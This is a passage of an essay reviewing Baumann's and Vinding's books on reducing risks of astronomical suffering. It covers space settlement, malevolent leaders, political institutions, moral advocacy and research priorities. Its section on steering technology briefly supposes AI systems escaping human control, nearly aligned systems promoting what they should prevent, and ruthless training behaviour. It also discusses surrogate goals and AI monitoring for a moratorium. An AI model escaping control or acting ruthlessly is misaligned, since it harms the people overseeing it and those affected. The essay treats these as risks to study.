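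To support this, the reviewer cited a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which some civilisations expand quickly and take over the space around them. The reviewer took it to mean that we are early and might be able to fill the universe with kindness before anyone else arrives. A commenter, apparently one of the model's makers, replied that the model implies there are many aliens out there now, whom we can't see because their light hasn't had time to reach us. This makes it less likely that we could prevent alien s-risks before they begin, and more likely that someone else will take the places we leave empty.

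Ćirković makes the related argument that if humans do not spread into space, other species will use its resources, with no guarantee that they would cause less suffering than we would. He thinks this holds even if we are the first intelligent species in the galaxy, because a later one could settle it instead. But aliens might not cause more suffering than we would, and he accepts in a footnote that a galaxy at peace under an advanced non-human morality might be highly desirable.

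A simple model shows what the argument needs. For some region of space, let H be the suffering it would contain if humans settled it, A the suffering if aliens did, and N the suffering if nobody did. Let p be the chance that aliens will settle the region if we don't. Human settlement reduces expected suffering only if

H < pA + (1 − p)N.

If the region is lifeless, N is zero, and with p at one half, humans would have to cause less than half as much suffering as the aliens. If the region is already full of miserable wild creatures, N could be large, but H would be almost as large unless the settlers knew how to help those creatures and wanted to. People rarely try to relieve the suffering of wild animals on Earth, so it seems optimistic to expect them to do so on other planets. People who did want to help might send machines instead of settlers, which would avoid creating billions of new beings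 who could suffer.

We know almost nothing about A, N or p. Vinding seems to recognise this, since he lists the probability of sentient life elsewhere among the open questions for research. He expects any answers to be speculative, but thinks even slightly better ones could be very valuable. We have more evidence about H, from how people have treated animals and each other, and Vinding's pessimism rests mainly on that evidence. Gottlieb expects technology to make cruelty unprofitable, so is more hopeful, and would favour settling space if pressed for an answer, though without much confidence.

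Vinding doesn't recommend opposing settlement in every case. If it can't be stopped, he would prefer settlers who care about suffering, and he warns that talking compassionate people out of going could leave space to less compassionate ones. The same reasoning would favour human settlers over aliens if we had reason to think the aliens were crueller. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, goes further and calls settlement humanity's best chance of long-term survival. But some of the risks of settlement could do far more harm than all the good humanity might achieve, so on a mildly suffering-focused view he thinks we must make it as safe as possible. That would require rules for governing space, and he isn't sure anyone will establish them in time.

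## Lowering the risk through politics and technology

Much of Baumann's practical advice concerns things people can influence now, such as how well governments work, who leads them and how new technologies develop. It is too early to write detailed laws for colonies that may be centuries away.

### Conditions that many disasters share

Any single scenario is highly speculative, so Baumann doesn't plan around one. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he turns to risk factors, conditions such as conflict or polarisation that make many different s-risks more likely or worse. He borrows the idea from disaster prevention. Bad government, for example, can delay the rescue after an earthquake and so raise the number of deaths, even though it doesn't cause the earthquake.

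Similarly, doctors can't tell a healthy thirty-year-old which disease will kill her, but they can tell her not to smoke, because smoking makes many diseases more likely. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* adds that some risk factors matter only for s-risks, while others also increase the risk of extinction or of suffering in the near term. People who disagree about whether the future is worth having can still work together to reduce the shared risk factors.

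Baumann has to choose his risk factors by reasoning and by looking at smaller atrocities. Researchers could show that smoking is dangerous by following large numbers of smokers and non-smokers, but nobody can compare civilisations that ended in an s-risk with civilisations that avoided one. Baumann names four factors in the book.

Advanced capabilities come first because a civilisation's capabilities set an upper limit on how much suffering it can cause. Even an extremely cruel civilisation would not cause suffering on an astronomical scale if it stayed on Earth with today's computers.

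People may fail to prevent suffering because they don't know about it, don't care, or care but can't coordinate. For example, a company might be willing to pay to spare its sentient programs pain, but lose its customers to a cheaper rival that doesn't. Protecting the programs would then require a law, and making the company's managers kinder would achieve little.

Conflict and hostility make it more likely that someone will carry out a terrible threat. They also make the enemy's suffering seem deserved and leave both sides with less time and goodwill for shared problems. Malevolent actors also raise the risk, because they may want others to suffer or be willing to torment people for power. Advanced technology would allow them to cause suffering on a much larger scale.

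Baumann thinks these factors compound. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is one in 10,000 without a serious conflict or a malevolent leader, and that either one alone would triple it. Both together would raise the chance to five in 10,000 if their effects added up, or nine in 10,000 if they multiplied. Keeping the malevolent leader out of power during a conflict would lower the chance to three in 10,000 in either case, so it would reduce the risk three times as much if the effects multiply.

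Multiplication is plausible for this pair. A cruel leader in a peaceful country may face hostile courts and newspapers, whereas a war gives him emergency powers and an enemy to blame. It is less plausible for factors that overlap. Conflict is one reason that people fail to prevent suffering, so counting both would exaggerate the danger. But if most s-risks require several factors at once, we can make them much less likely by working on whichever factor is easiest to change.

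### Malevolent leaders

In 2020, Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argued that keeping such people out of power would be valuable on almost any moral view. They use "malevolent" for people who score very highly on at least some of four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism, which involves manipulating others and caring little about morality.
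- Narcissism, an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration.
- Psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of guilt.
- Sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's pain.

These traits tend to occur together, and most people have them to some slight degree.

Much of the evidence is historical. Stalin gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had a film made of the slow deaths of the men who tried to kill him in 1944 and, according to Albert Speer, watched it over and over. Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did much less harm, which suggests that a dictator's personality matters. Althaus and Baumann also cite Gallagher and Allen, who found that American presidents who scored higher for altruism were less likely to use military force.

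A malevolent leader with advanced technology might do permanent damage. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient artificial intelligence and the means to copy his mind into a computer. He would never die, and nobody would be left to restrain him. Malevolent people also seem more willing to make threats and take extreme risks, so conflicts involving them are more likely to escalate.

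They admit that biographers may notice more cruelty in leaders who killed millions and overlook it in leaders who did good. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad conditions, such as international conflict, "fairly weak". They also think fascism and other extremist ideologies have plausibly influenced history much more than any leader's personality. They focus on personality anyway because tens of millions of people already oppose such ideologies or work for political stability. This reason is good only if something useful can be done about personality.

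Recognising malevolent people is harder than it looks in hindsight. Churchill said that Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Psychologists mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can answer dishonestly. A standard checklist for psychopathy gives points for impulsiveness, although Althaus and Baumann think callous people with good self-control are probably more dangerous. Research on psychopaths also tends to rely on people whom the police have caught or doctors diagnosed.

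Althaus and Baumann want tests for malevolent traits that people can't easily cheat. Former colleagues could describe a candidate, though he may have charmed or bribed them. Brain scans might one day detect pleasure at the sight of someone in pain, but researchers would have to develop such a scan by studying known psychopaths, who may differ from undetected ones.

Even a good test would make many mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 candidates for high office are malevolent, and that a test correctly classifies 95 per cent of malevolent people and 95 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 95 malevolent candidates and 495 others, so only about one in six of those flagged would be malevolent. That error rate might be acceptable for a few extremely powerful jobs. Althaus and Baumann compare such screening to a top-secret security clearance, for which investigators question former spouses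 and examine medical records.

They also warn that governments might use such tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths. This is a serious problem because a dictator would control the testing in his own country. The tests would be most trustworthy in countries with independent courts and journalists, which already have other ways to stop a tyrant. Investigative journalism and legal protection for whistleblowers seem more promising in the near future, since they concern what a leader has done and require no new science.

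Althaus and Baumann favour stable democracy, the separation of powers and less combative politics as political safeguards. Revolutions tend to give an advantage to people willing to betray and murder their rivals. Althaus and Baumann note that officials chosen by lot would be malevolent as often as the general population, which may be better than a contest that the most ruthless tend to win. They suspect that others have already introduced many of the best political measures.

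Althaus and Baumann's proposals about technology are more original. Some plans for training powerful AI rely on feedback from one person or a small group, who would then have enormous influence, so they want to screen these people for malevolence. They would also screen the first people whose brains are copied into a computer. Finally, they want AI developers to design training that rewards cooperation, because ruthless behaviour might otherwise benefit the system.

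Most controversially, Althaus and Baumann propose that if parents someday choose embryos for their likely personalities, they avoid those with the highest genetic scores for the Dark Tetrad, such as the top 1 per cent. Althaus and Baumann say they aren't advocating genetic enhancement in itself, and they think it would be premature to campaign publicly for such selection. A regime could label independence "antisocial" and breed for obedience, which would make permanent tyranny more likely. This danger seems grave enough to set the proposal aside until someone knows how to prevent such abuse.

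### Fanatics as well as sadists

Later work has shifted some attention from cruel personalities to ideologies. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an evil "them", and a willingness to use any means. It attributes eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, including the Second World War and the Taiping Rebellion in China, largely to fanaticism. Hitler, Stalin and Mao appear in both this argument and the one about malevolence, so we can't tell from their regimes whether the leaders' traits or their ideologies mattered more.

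Fanatics are especially relevant to s-risks because many of them think wrongdoers ought to suffer. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus worries that they might consider it good to inflict extreme suffering on everyone outside their ideology, which could mean most of humanity. A reply in the discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* contrasts them with "pure conquerors", who want territory or power, have no reason to torment anyone forever, and would be more open to compromise.

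Another commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that confident mainstream ideologies can be just as dangerous. The commenter's example is the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66, which Western powers encouraged and supported with intelligence, and which gave rise to the phrase "Jakarta Method". If the commenter is right, people who watch only for obvious extremists will miss some of the danger, including any in their own political camp.

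The measurement of malevolence has also attracted more interest. The EA Forum's *Risks from malevolent actors* page lists several later posts on the subject, one of which gives reasons for optimism. A profile of the same title by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, is more reserved. It describes the problem as "sometimes recommended" and says there are fewer known opportunities to make a large difference on it than on the organisation's top priorities.

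### Better political systems

Baumann's ninth chapter, "Better Politics", moves from bad leaders to the systems that select and restrain them. In a 2020 overview for the Center for Reducing Suffering, he suggests that, since we can see so little of the distant future, we might aim for society to work as well as possible in 2100. He is mainly concerned about polarisation, poor government decisions and the neglect of future generations. Possible remedies include prediction markets, where participants bet on what will happen, and institutions that represent future people. He thinks unwritten norms matter just as much. For example, most people in democracies accept that they mustn't attack their opponents, but there is no comparable norm of describing opponents' views fairly.

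He worries more about decline than about present faults. A totalitarian system might become permanent even if its rulers changed, much as feudalism survived the deaths of individual kings. But he doubts that totalitarian regimes are necessarily a large s-risk, since a government could control every detail of its citizens' lives without creating astronomical suffering. Ideologies that intensify conflict may be the greater danger, under any form of government.

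A well-run democracy could also pursue harmful goals efficiently. If voters care nothing for farm animals, for example, a more competent government may help farmers keep more of them. Baumann recognises that this could be a reason to work on people's values before their institutions.

In the book he prefers parliamentary systems to presidential ones. This fits his concern about malevolent leaders, since a parliament can remove a prime minister by a vote of no confidence, whereas a president usually serves a fixed term and is hard to dismiss. In an interview with The New Republic, the political scientist Copelovitch draws on Juan Linz's well-known article *The Perils of Presidentialism* to argue that presidents are harder to hold to account. The interviewer points out that Britain has a prime minister and isn't doing perfectly either.

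One troubled country is weak evidence, so it is better to compare many. *Best Consequentialists in Poli Sci #1* praises a study by Gerring, Thacker and Moreno that used statistical data to compare the outcomes of parliamentary and presidential systems across countries. They found that parliamentary systems were associated with better government, most clearly in economic and human development.

But countries don't adopt constitutions at random. Presidential systems are common in Latin America and parliamentary ones in western Europe, and these regions differ in many other ways. The political scientist José Antonio Cheibub has argued that presidential democracies collapse more often because many of them arose in countries with a history of military rule. If so, changing the constitution might not help much.

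*Democratic Design and the Twin Contemporary Challenges* distinguishes at least six types of democracy, because party and electoral systems matter as well as the choice between a president and a prime minister. It argues that power can become too fragmented or too concentrated in all of them. A prime minister whose party has a large, loyal majority may face less resistance than an American president. Australia limits this risk with an elected upper house that can block the government's laws, although only the lower house chooses the government.

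A parliamentary constitution also didn't stop Mussolini, whom Althaus and Baumann list as a malevolent leader, from becoming prime minister of Italy in 1922. A vote of no confidence is useful only while members of parliament are willing and able to hold one.

The evidence therefore supports a mild preference for parliamentary government, but it doesn't show that campaigning for it is a good way to reduce s-risks. Baumann notes that countries rarely change their systems and that people in power tend to block reform. Britain has debated its voting system for centuries and still elects its parliament by first past the post. He also acknowledges that many people already work on political reform, that experts disagree about which voting method is best, and that reforms can backfire. He would make political reform a top priority only if someone found a proposal that was achievable and very likely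 to help. The best opportunity may come when a new democracy is writing its constitution.

### Vinding's reasoned politics

For more detail on politics, Baumann recommends Vinding's *Reasoned Politics*. Its central method is to first work out which values people want politics to serve, and then examine the evidence to find the policies that best serve those values. For example, two people who both want less animal suffering may disagree about a tax on meat. Under this method, they would recognize that they disagree about the tax's effects and look at what happened where governments tried similar taxes.

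In *Reasoned Politics*, Vinding (2022) bases his values on the suffering of all sentient beings and then asks which policies seem most likely to relieve severe suffering. A reader with other values could follow the same method and reach different policies. Choosing values and judging policies are harder to keep separate in practice, because people who like a policy tend to accept weak evidence for it. Vinding hopes that findings in political psychology can help by suggesting better norms for debate and cooperation.

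*Book review* (2023) agrees with almost all of this but doubts that reason alone can hold a political movement together. The blogger guesses that about 95 per cent of people also need a personal and social bond, and reports that Vinding sees the same problem. A party that reasons carefully might be right about policy and still lose to one that gives its supporters a sense of belonging. The method may therefore work better as a habit for people in existing parties and government departments than as the basis of a new movement.

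Vinding also thinks society should stay far enough from the worst outcomes that one more mistake wouldn't bring them about. Suppose a tyrant needs to defeat the press, the courts and the electoral system, and has a one-in-ten chance of defeating each. If those chances are independent, his chance of defeating all three is one in 1,000. In a country where only fair elections remain, his chance of success is one in ten. The difference will usually be smaller, because a leader who controls the courts can silence journalists more easily.

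This idea is useful to people who fear s-risks but can't predict them, because it gives them a reason to repair safeguards before anyone knows which will matter. But it isn't always clear which direction is safer. A powerful world government might move us further from war but closer to a global dictatorship, and we would still have to judge which was worse and which was more likely.

### Steering technology

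Institutions can take generations to change, and new technology may arrive sooner. Baumann notes in his 2020 overview that if an event such as the arrival of transformative AI is close, it might be better to focus on that than on how well society works in 2100.

Although advanced capabilities are a risk factor, Baumann argues in his tenth chapter that nobody can realistically halt technological progress. Companies and governments have strong reasons to develop useful technology, and those that stop may fall behind those that don't. A small group worried about suffering has little hope of overcoming these incentives, and would probably make enemies by trying. Baumann would rather influence which technologies people develop and how they use them.

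He turns to AI safety because AI could affect almost everything else on his list. Powerful systems might make and carry out threats, help a dictator hold power, or run sentient programs of their own. Early decisions about their design could also be hard to reverse.

Some AI safety work is more relevant to s-risks than the rest. Much of the field is about alignment, which means getting a system to do what its designers intend. Success would reduce the danger from systems that escape human control, but it wouldn't protect animals or sentient programs if the designers didn't care about them. Nearly succeeding might be worse than failing completely. A system whose goals had nothing to do with people might ignore their feelings, whereas one that almost shared our values could end up promoting what it should prevent, as in the near misses that DiGiovanni describes.

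Baumann is therefore especially interested in preventing the worst kinds of failure. Designers could try to ensure that a system that goes wrong does so without causing suffering, and that AI systems with different owners can bargain without threatening each other. He has also proposed giving a system a "surrogate goal". An enemy might threaten to torture people unless an AI gives in. If the AI cared just as much about preventing anyone from making a certain metal sphere, the enemy could threaten to make the sphere instead, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody.

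This would work only if the enemy believed that the AI really cared about the sphere and found threatening it at least as easy as threatening people. The AI would also have to be no more willing to give in than before, or its owners would have reason to remove the surrogate goal. Even then, the enemy might prefer to torture people out of hatred, so the idea is more promising against a calculating opponent than against the sadists and fanatics who worry Althaus.

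Since Baumann's book, other writers have challenged the assumption that AI progress can't be stopped. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how the world could build the means to monitor and restrict dangerous AI activities, then use them for a global moratorium on developing and deploying the most advanced systems. The moratorium would last until experts had good reason to think progress could resume without risking catastrophe.

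A plan for a halt isn't evidence that governments will agree to one, and the incentives Baumann describes remain. But the plan covers only the most advanced AI, so someone could share his doubts about stopping progress in general and still think it worth trying. A moratorium would give people time to work on the other risk factors. Its effect on s-risks would also depend on the conditions for ending it. If those conditions covered only human survival and control, development could resume before anyone knew how to keep the new systems from suffering.

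## Changing values, cooperating and building a research field

A pause in AI development would protect sentient programs only if the people who ended the pause cared what happened to the programs. Many of the safeguards Baumann and Vinding discuss depend on this kind of concern, so both also want to change people's values. Rozas reports that Baumann focuses more on moral advocacy than on political reform because he considers the values of future individuals one of the strongest influences on the far future.

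Moral circle expansion is a form of moral advocacy that tries to get people to take seriously the interests of more kinds of sentient beings. Anthis and Paez argue in *Moral circle expansion* for prioritizing it because a lack of moral consideration already harms many beings and could harm an astronomical number in the future.

Vinding argues that being able to feel is enough for an animal's pain to count as much as a human's. People usually justify discounting it by pointing to something animals lack, such as advanced reasoning or moral responsibility. But some humans lack these too, and we don't think their pain matters less.

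He expects minds without bodies to be harder to care about. Scientists have partly revived the brains of dead pigs in an isolated chamber. The pigs reportedly didn't regain consciousness, but such a brain might suffer without a face or voice to express it. A sentient program would have the same disadvantage. But people may find it easier to support protecting future minds, because they don't eat such minds and wouldn't have to change how they live.

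For animals alive now, Vinding would put most of the effort into changing laws and institutions rather than diets. In a 2017 survey, almost half of Americans supported a ban on factory farming and slaughterhouses, although people strongly back the status quo when asked about their own consumption. He sees a chance to bring behaviour into line with beliefs people already hold. But survey respondents don't have to live with the ban they support, and when Swiss campaigners forced a national vote on banning factory farming in 2022, about 63 per cent of voters rejected it.

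### Whether new values would last

In *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, Baumann (2017) names three assumptions behind the strategy. Advocacy must increase the number of people who hold a value, the value must lead them to act better, and human values must still have some influence over the future. He thinks all three are likely to hold, though an uncontrolled AI or ruthless competition could make everyone's values irrelevant.

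A small minority who care about suffering may be enough to prevent much of it. Societies that care little about farm animals still stun them before slaughter and pass basic welfare laws, which Baumann thinks prevents a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. If future technology makes it easier to act on compassion, even a little compassion could prevent a lot of suffering.

He takes seriously the possibility that values drift back to an equilibrium. Campaigns can provoke their opponents, as the Westboro Baptist Church may have done by inspiring more people to defend gay rights. Most positions people advocated in the past no longer matter to anyone. But he also points to democracy, feminism and anti-racism, which changed whole societies at least partly because people argued for them.

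These examples show that values can change greatly and stay changed for generations. They are weaker evidence about thousands of years, and they are all successes. To estimate how long a campaign's effects usually last, historians would have to include the campaigns that failed and ask which successes would have happened anyway. Baumann himself raises the second question about slavery, which may have ended because of the abolitionists or because industry no longer needed slaves. Vinding is more confident that individuals change values. Several people often make the same invention at about the same time, but he doubts that there would have been communist revolutions without Marx.

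Baumann suggests that the effect of advocacy might grow over time, since converts can win further converts. If each activist recruits 1.1 successors per generation, 1,000 activists will have about 6,700 successors after twenty generations, but only about 120 if each recruits 0.9. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and it probably differs between movements.

The case for advocacy is stronger if values need to last only until some decisive event. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that people alive today may well live to see a lock-in of values or institutions. In that case, a change that lasted fifty years could be enough, provided it reached whoever was then in control. Baumann similarly expects new altruists to influence important events in the coming decades and centuries, even if society's values later revert.

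Another difficulty is that the durability of values can affect importance and tractability in opposite directions, as a commenter on *Why I'm skeptical of moral circle expansion as a cause area* notes. Values that are hard to change are worth changing because the change will last, but each campaign achieves less. When values are easy to change, the next campaign may reverse them just as easily.

### How a wider moral circle could backfire

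According to Rozas, Baumann warns in his book that moral circle expansion could do harm if it encouraged conflict or led future agents to endorse the wrong values. Rozas calls this claim controversial and thinks such scenarios are significantly less plausible than those in which expansion does a great deal of good.

Vinding explains how caring about more beings could lead to more suffering. Many people think happiness can outweigh extreme suffering. Some think factory farming is good for the animals because they would otherwise never have lived, and many more think life in the wild is good on balance. If these people cared more about animals, they might want more of them to exist, perhaps on other planets. Baumann's essay gives the present-day example of animal rights advocates, many of whom support preserving wilderness despite the suffering in it.

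Conflict could arise in at least two ways. A threat to torture sentient programs works only against someone who cares about them, so the enemies of a compassionate civilisation would have more potential hostages. Advocacy can also make people hostile. Vinding cites an American study in which people rated vegans more negatively than atheists, and some vegans said that friends or relatives had stopped contacting them. Few people organise against an idea before it threatens their interests. This may explain why there was no movement in 2017 against antispeciesism, the view that a being's species doesn't affect how much its suffering matters, though Baumann found that absence reassuring at the time.

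Rozas's reply doesn't settle the matter, because it is mainly about how likely the bad scenarios are. For example, a campaign with a 90 per cent chance of preventing 10 units of suffering and a 10 per cent chance of causing 100 would prevent 9 units in expectation and cause 10. It would do more harm than good in expectation, even though it would probably succeed. Baumann's case for working on s-risks, which Rozas mostly accepts, also relies on giving weight to unlikely disasters. Rozas would have to argue that the harm, if it came, would not be much greater than the benefit.

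Experiments could test some of the disagreement. Researchers could randomly assign people to hear arguments for caring about animals, arguments for caring about suffering, or neither, then ask them a year later whether they would take wildlife to a lifeless planet and whether they would help starving wild animals. If those who heard the arguments about animals were the keenest to spread wildlife, Baumann's worry about values would look justified. If they mostly wanted to help the starving animals, Rozas would have the better case. To study conflict, historians could check whether opponents of past campaigns became more hostile and whether they later repealed the reforms. This evidence would not show how people will treat artificial minds in several centuries, but at present the two sides have little more than their impressions.

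*The hidden complexity of "moral circles"* very tentatively concludes that changing attitudes could do more good than changing behaviour but may carry slightly more risk of backfiring. It also suggests that harming vulnerable beings may be easier than helping them. If so, stopping people from excluding beings they already care about might be worth more than persuading them to include new ones.

Others doubt that the size of the moral circle is what matters most. They include Schubert (2022), in *Moral circle expansion isn't the key value change we need*, and Ruiz (2026), who proposes a pluralist account of moral progress in *Beyond the Expanding Circle*. Vinding would rather promote concern for suffering, or at least emphasise it most. This would address the danger that people who come to care about animals will want to create more of them. It may do less to prevent conflict, since prioritising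 suffering is itself controversial.

Vinding hopes to avoid much of the controversy by appealing to the concern people already have about suffering. In a large survey by the Future of Life Institute, about a third of respondents said that minimising suffering should be the main aim of a future civilisation, more than chose any other aim. He suggests that humanity's values are perhaps 30 degrees away from the goal of reducing suffering, where 180 degrees would be the opposite. If we take the image literally, those values could move at most 30 degrees closer to the goal but 150 degrees further from it. He therefore thinks that putting people off could do many times more harm than winning them over would do good.

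### Cooperating with people who disagree

Vinding's chapter on cooperation begins with what philosophers call moral trade, in which opponents gain by making deals with each other. If a Republican and a Democrat each give $1,000 to their own party, their donations largely cancel out. If they instead give the money to a charity they both like, the charity gets $2,000 and neither party gains an advantage.

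Moral trades can look like betrayal. Studies have found that people place less trust in consequentialists, who judge acts only by their results, than in people with firm principles. Someone who readily trades away a commitment may therefore find fewer partners later. Vinding recommends caution about such trades and strict adherence to ordinary rules such as honesty and non-aggression. Firm rules also guard against self-interest, which can distort a person's judgment about when breaking them would be best.

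He also draws on the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating in any one round but both do better if they keep cooperating. The winning strategy was to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. When Axelrod added random mistakes, a more forgiving version did better. It cooperated in 10 per cent of the cases where the original would have retaliated, so that one mistake didn't lead to endless retaliation.

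These results apply to players who can reward and punish each other. Farm animals, sentient programs and people who haven't been born can't do either. A meat company and its customers can cooperate at the animals' expense. Cooperation helps the beings Vinding is most worried about only if one of the cooperating parties represents their interests, which is another reason he needs moral advocacy to succeed.

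But advocacy may itself be uncooperative. In *Against moral advocacy*, an essay both authors discuss, Paul Christiano argues that spreading one's values is often zero-sum, with rival groups spending money to cancel each other out. Baumann answers that altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, since nobody wants to minimise welfare. Vinding argues that we all have an interest in hearing the best arguments for views we might adopt. He appeals to John Stuart Mill, who thought that silencing an opinion robs even those who disagree with it of the chance to correct their errors or understand the truth more clearly.

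Mill's point is a good defence of publishing books like these, but it applies less well to documentaries or compassion training, which Vinding also recommends. These can change how people feel without giving them an argument to examine. Baumann similarly sees no problem with advocacy that helps people reach the view they would hold after reflection, but accepts that merely promoting one's own values can be a problem for cooperation.

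Vinding argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that people with suffering-focused views make effective altruism safer for everyone else. He said that those in the movement are unusually cooperative and prudent compared with others who share their values, and can steer those others away from naive or dangerous ideas. Pushing them out would remove that influence, which he argued would be bad for people with almost any values.

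A cautious teacher is probably better placed than a critic to influence someone who already thinks suffering outweighs everything. But the teacher also introduces the view to new people, and a few of them might be reckless. The overall effect on safety depends on how many reckless people such teachers restrain and how many they create. Vinding gives no figures for either, though he takes the danger of violence seriously enough to spend part of his book arguing against it.

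He doubts that a small group can make the whole world more cooperative, but he thinks people who want to reduce suffering can cooperate with each other and should make this a high priority. A shared goal does not guarantee cooperation. Hooke and Newton, for example, both wanted to discover the truth but quarrelled bitterly.

### Pearce's plan to abolish suffering

Some people who want to reduce suffering hope that biotechnology will eventually end it. The philosopher David Pearce calls this the abolitionist project. He wants to rewrite the genomes of humans and other animals so that none of them can suffer, and expects this to become possible within the next few centuries. Lewis Mancini, a doctor, proposed much the same thing in 1990, five years before Pearce published his manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*. Mancini argued that a mind with only varying degrees of pleasure could do everything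 useful that ours can, though he thought the change would probably take thousands of years.

Jo Cameron, a retired Scottish schoolteacher, makes the idea easier to believe. She reported no pain after an operation that is normally agonising, and doctors traced this to mutations in two genes. She also says she has never felt anxious or depressed. She has led a normal life and is reportedly very kind.

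Vinding accepts that life without suffering is possible in principle, but wouldn't make achieving it a priority. Pearce himself thinks values are a bigger obstacle than technology, so Vinding would work on values first. Vinding also thinks that preventing suffering from spreading into space matters more than ending it on Earth a century earlier. He estimates that space could contain ten million times as much suffering as Earth ever will. If so, lowering the chance of the worst case by one in a million would prevent ten times as much suffering as abolishing all future suffering on Earth. This comparison depends on the assumption that somebody can lower the chance by that much.

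A defender of Pearce could reply that settlers who couldn't suffer would take less suffering into space with them, but Vinding answers that they might cause it in others. He cites research that found more empathy in adults who had experienced childhood trauma than in other adults, and argues that it could be very dangerous if the only beings able to prevent suffering on a large scale couldn't feel it. Cameron's kindness counts against this, as Vinding admits, and the trauma survivors may differ from other people in ways unrelated to their trauma. The evidence is too weak to justify leaving people in pain, and Vinding doesn't suggest that we should. He would start genetic engineering with traits such as compassion and prudence.

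He also doesn't think the task could ever be finished. Even if nobody were suffering any more, suffering could return, and somebody would have to watch for it.

### Research before action

Vinding thinks the most urgent need is for more people to study how to reduce suffering. He imagines a field with the depth and status of physics. It would use biology to understand suffering, physics to work out what a future civilisation could do, and the social sciences to judge what it would probably do. For now, he wants answers to basic questions, such as which s-risks matter most and whether discussing them publicly could make them more likely.

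Asked on the Effective Altruism Forum how he would spend a large budget, he said he would spend most of it on building this research field. So few people had worked on it that much of the discussion reflected their own speculative ideas, and he expected newcomers to make valuable discoveries fairly easily. According to Rozas, Baumann also regards building capacity and a movement as a sound way to prepare for later action.

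Both authors worry about committing too early. A donor who spends everything on one technology will have wasted the money if a different technology turns out to matter, whereas people who care about suffering can change their plans when they learn more. Vinding quotes Tomasik's example of a campaigner against climate change who later discovers that warming would have reduced wild animals' suffering. That campaign would have done harm, but promoting concern about suffering would have created people able to act on the discovery.

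Vinding names three organisations through which readers can support such work. He discloses that he helped to found one of them, the Center for Reducing Suffering, and that the parent organisation of another, the Center on Long-Term Risk, partly funded his book. His argument for research doesn't depend on these groups, but an outsider should judge whether they are the best places to donate.

### How anyone could tell that it is working

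Donors can check some of what direct charity achieves. Vinding cites an estimate by Animal Charity Evaluators that $1,000 given to its most recommended charities spares more than 4,000 animals a life on a factory farm. Even if that estimate is ten times too high, the donation spares more than 400 animals, and an investigator can find out whether a company got rid of its cages. By contrast, if an s-risk never happens, nobody will know whether research prevented it.

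The number of new activists and the survival of an organization are easy to track, but both can be misleading signs of success. Vinding compares an activist who creates six new activists a year with one who creates four, and says the difference could be worth as much as a large donation. But if those activists mainly recruit more activists, the movement can grow for decades without preventing any suffering. The Center for Reducing Suffering was still asking donors to support its research in December 2024, which shows that it had lasted but not that its research had helped anyone.

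Changes of mind would be better evidence that the field is productive. Vinding says new findings should keep changing what researchers study, so a productive field ought to abandon some of its early recommendations and explain why. His later *Essays on Suffering-Focused Ethics* include one on why he wouldn't prioritise the abolitionist project, but he had already reached that conclusion in 2020. His more recent virtue-based approach comes closer to a revision, because it relies more on practical judgement than on calculating outcomes.

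Researchers could also make predictions that others can check within a few years, for instance about whether a particular campaign will provoke a backlash. They could say in advance what result would make them move money elsewhere, and ask whether anyone outside their circle, such as a government or an AI developer, has acted differently because of their work. None of this would prove that the distant future had improved, but repeated failure would be a good reason to stop.

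Vinding says we don't have to choose between research and action and should always do both. He also agrees with Tomasik that, because every action has many uncertain effects, most ways of reducing suffering don't differ in expected value by several orders of magnitude. If that is right, donors who split their money between helping farm animals and research are unlikely to give up much expected value, and they will be able to check at least some of the results.

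## How reviewers and readers received the books

Most people who responded publicly to the two books either belonged to the effective altruism movement or already cared about reducing suffering. Their responses were largely favourable, but a reviewer who agreed with most of Vinding's conclusions gave one of the more damaging assessments of his arguments.

### Praise from people close to the authors

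Vinding announced his book on the Effective Altruism Forum in *New book — “Suffering-Focused Ethics”*, which includes endorsements from Pearce, Mayerfeld, Leighton and Metzinger. Mayerfeld wrote that it "could be the most important book you will ever read". Pearce and the philosopher Oscar Horta, a co-founder of the charity Animal Ethics, endorsed Baumann's book, which Horta called "groundbreaking".

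Vinding's endorsers already had ties to his project. He takes his definition of suffering from Mayerfeld and the idea of existence bias from Metzinger, and he devotes a chapter to Pearce's plan to abolish suffering. He and Leighton endorsed each other. Leighton's announcement, *New book*, quotes Vinding as saying that *The Tango of Ethics* charts "a radical yet pragmatic path forward".

The praise may still be sincere. Mayerfeld and Metzinger were university professors with little to gain from recommending a self-published book, and Mayerfeld was well placed to notice if Vinding had misrepresented his work. But authors choose whom to ask and can leave out lukewarm replies, so endorsements are very weak evidence of what a typical reader thought.

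In his endorsement, Metzinger also suggests why other academics might stay away. He calls suffering a neglected topic that "is not good for your academic career". If he is right, a shortage of academic reviews would be weak evidence against the books. A simpler explanation is that journals and newspapers rarely review books without an established publisher.

Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, has recommended Vinding's *Compassionate Purpose*, telling readers that it may change their lives. The book is a later guide to personal development that completes a three-book series on reducing suffering. Singer's endorsement doesn't extend to the arguments of *Suffering-Focused Ethics*.

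### Persuaded or informed

A self-described non-expert posted a "Short Review on Part I" in the comments on Vinding's announcement. The reviewer was impressed by the number of arguments and counterarguments and was glad to have read them, but felt "persuaded, not explained to". According to the reviewer, Vinding often reported that a philosopher believed something without giving the philosopher's reasons, and he could retreat to a less demanding view whenever an argument ran into trouble. The reviewer also thought that Vinding made no major concessions and that he stated objections briefly before answering them at length.

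Vinding asked for an example of a retreat. He said he never gives up the view he defends in his fourth and fifth chapters, and only points out that other people can hold milder views. The reviewer went back to the book, couldn't find an example and withdrew the complaint.

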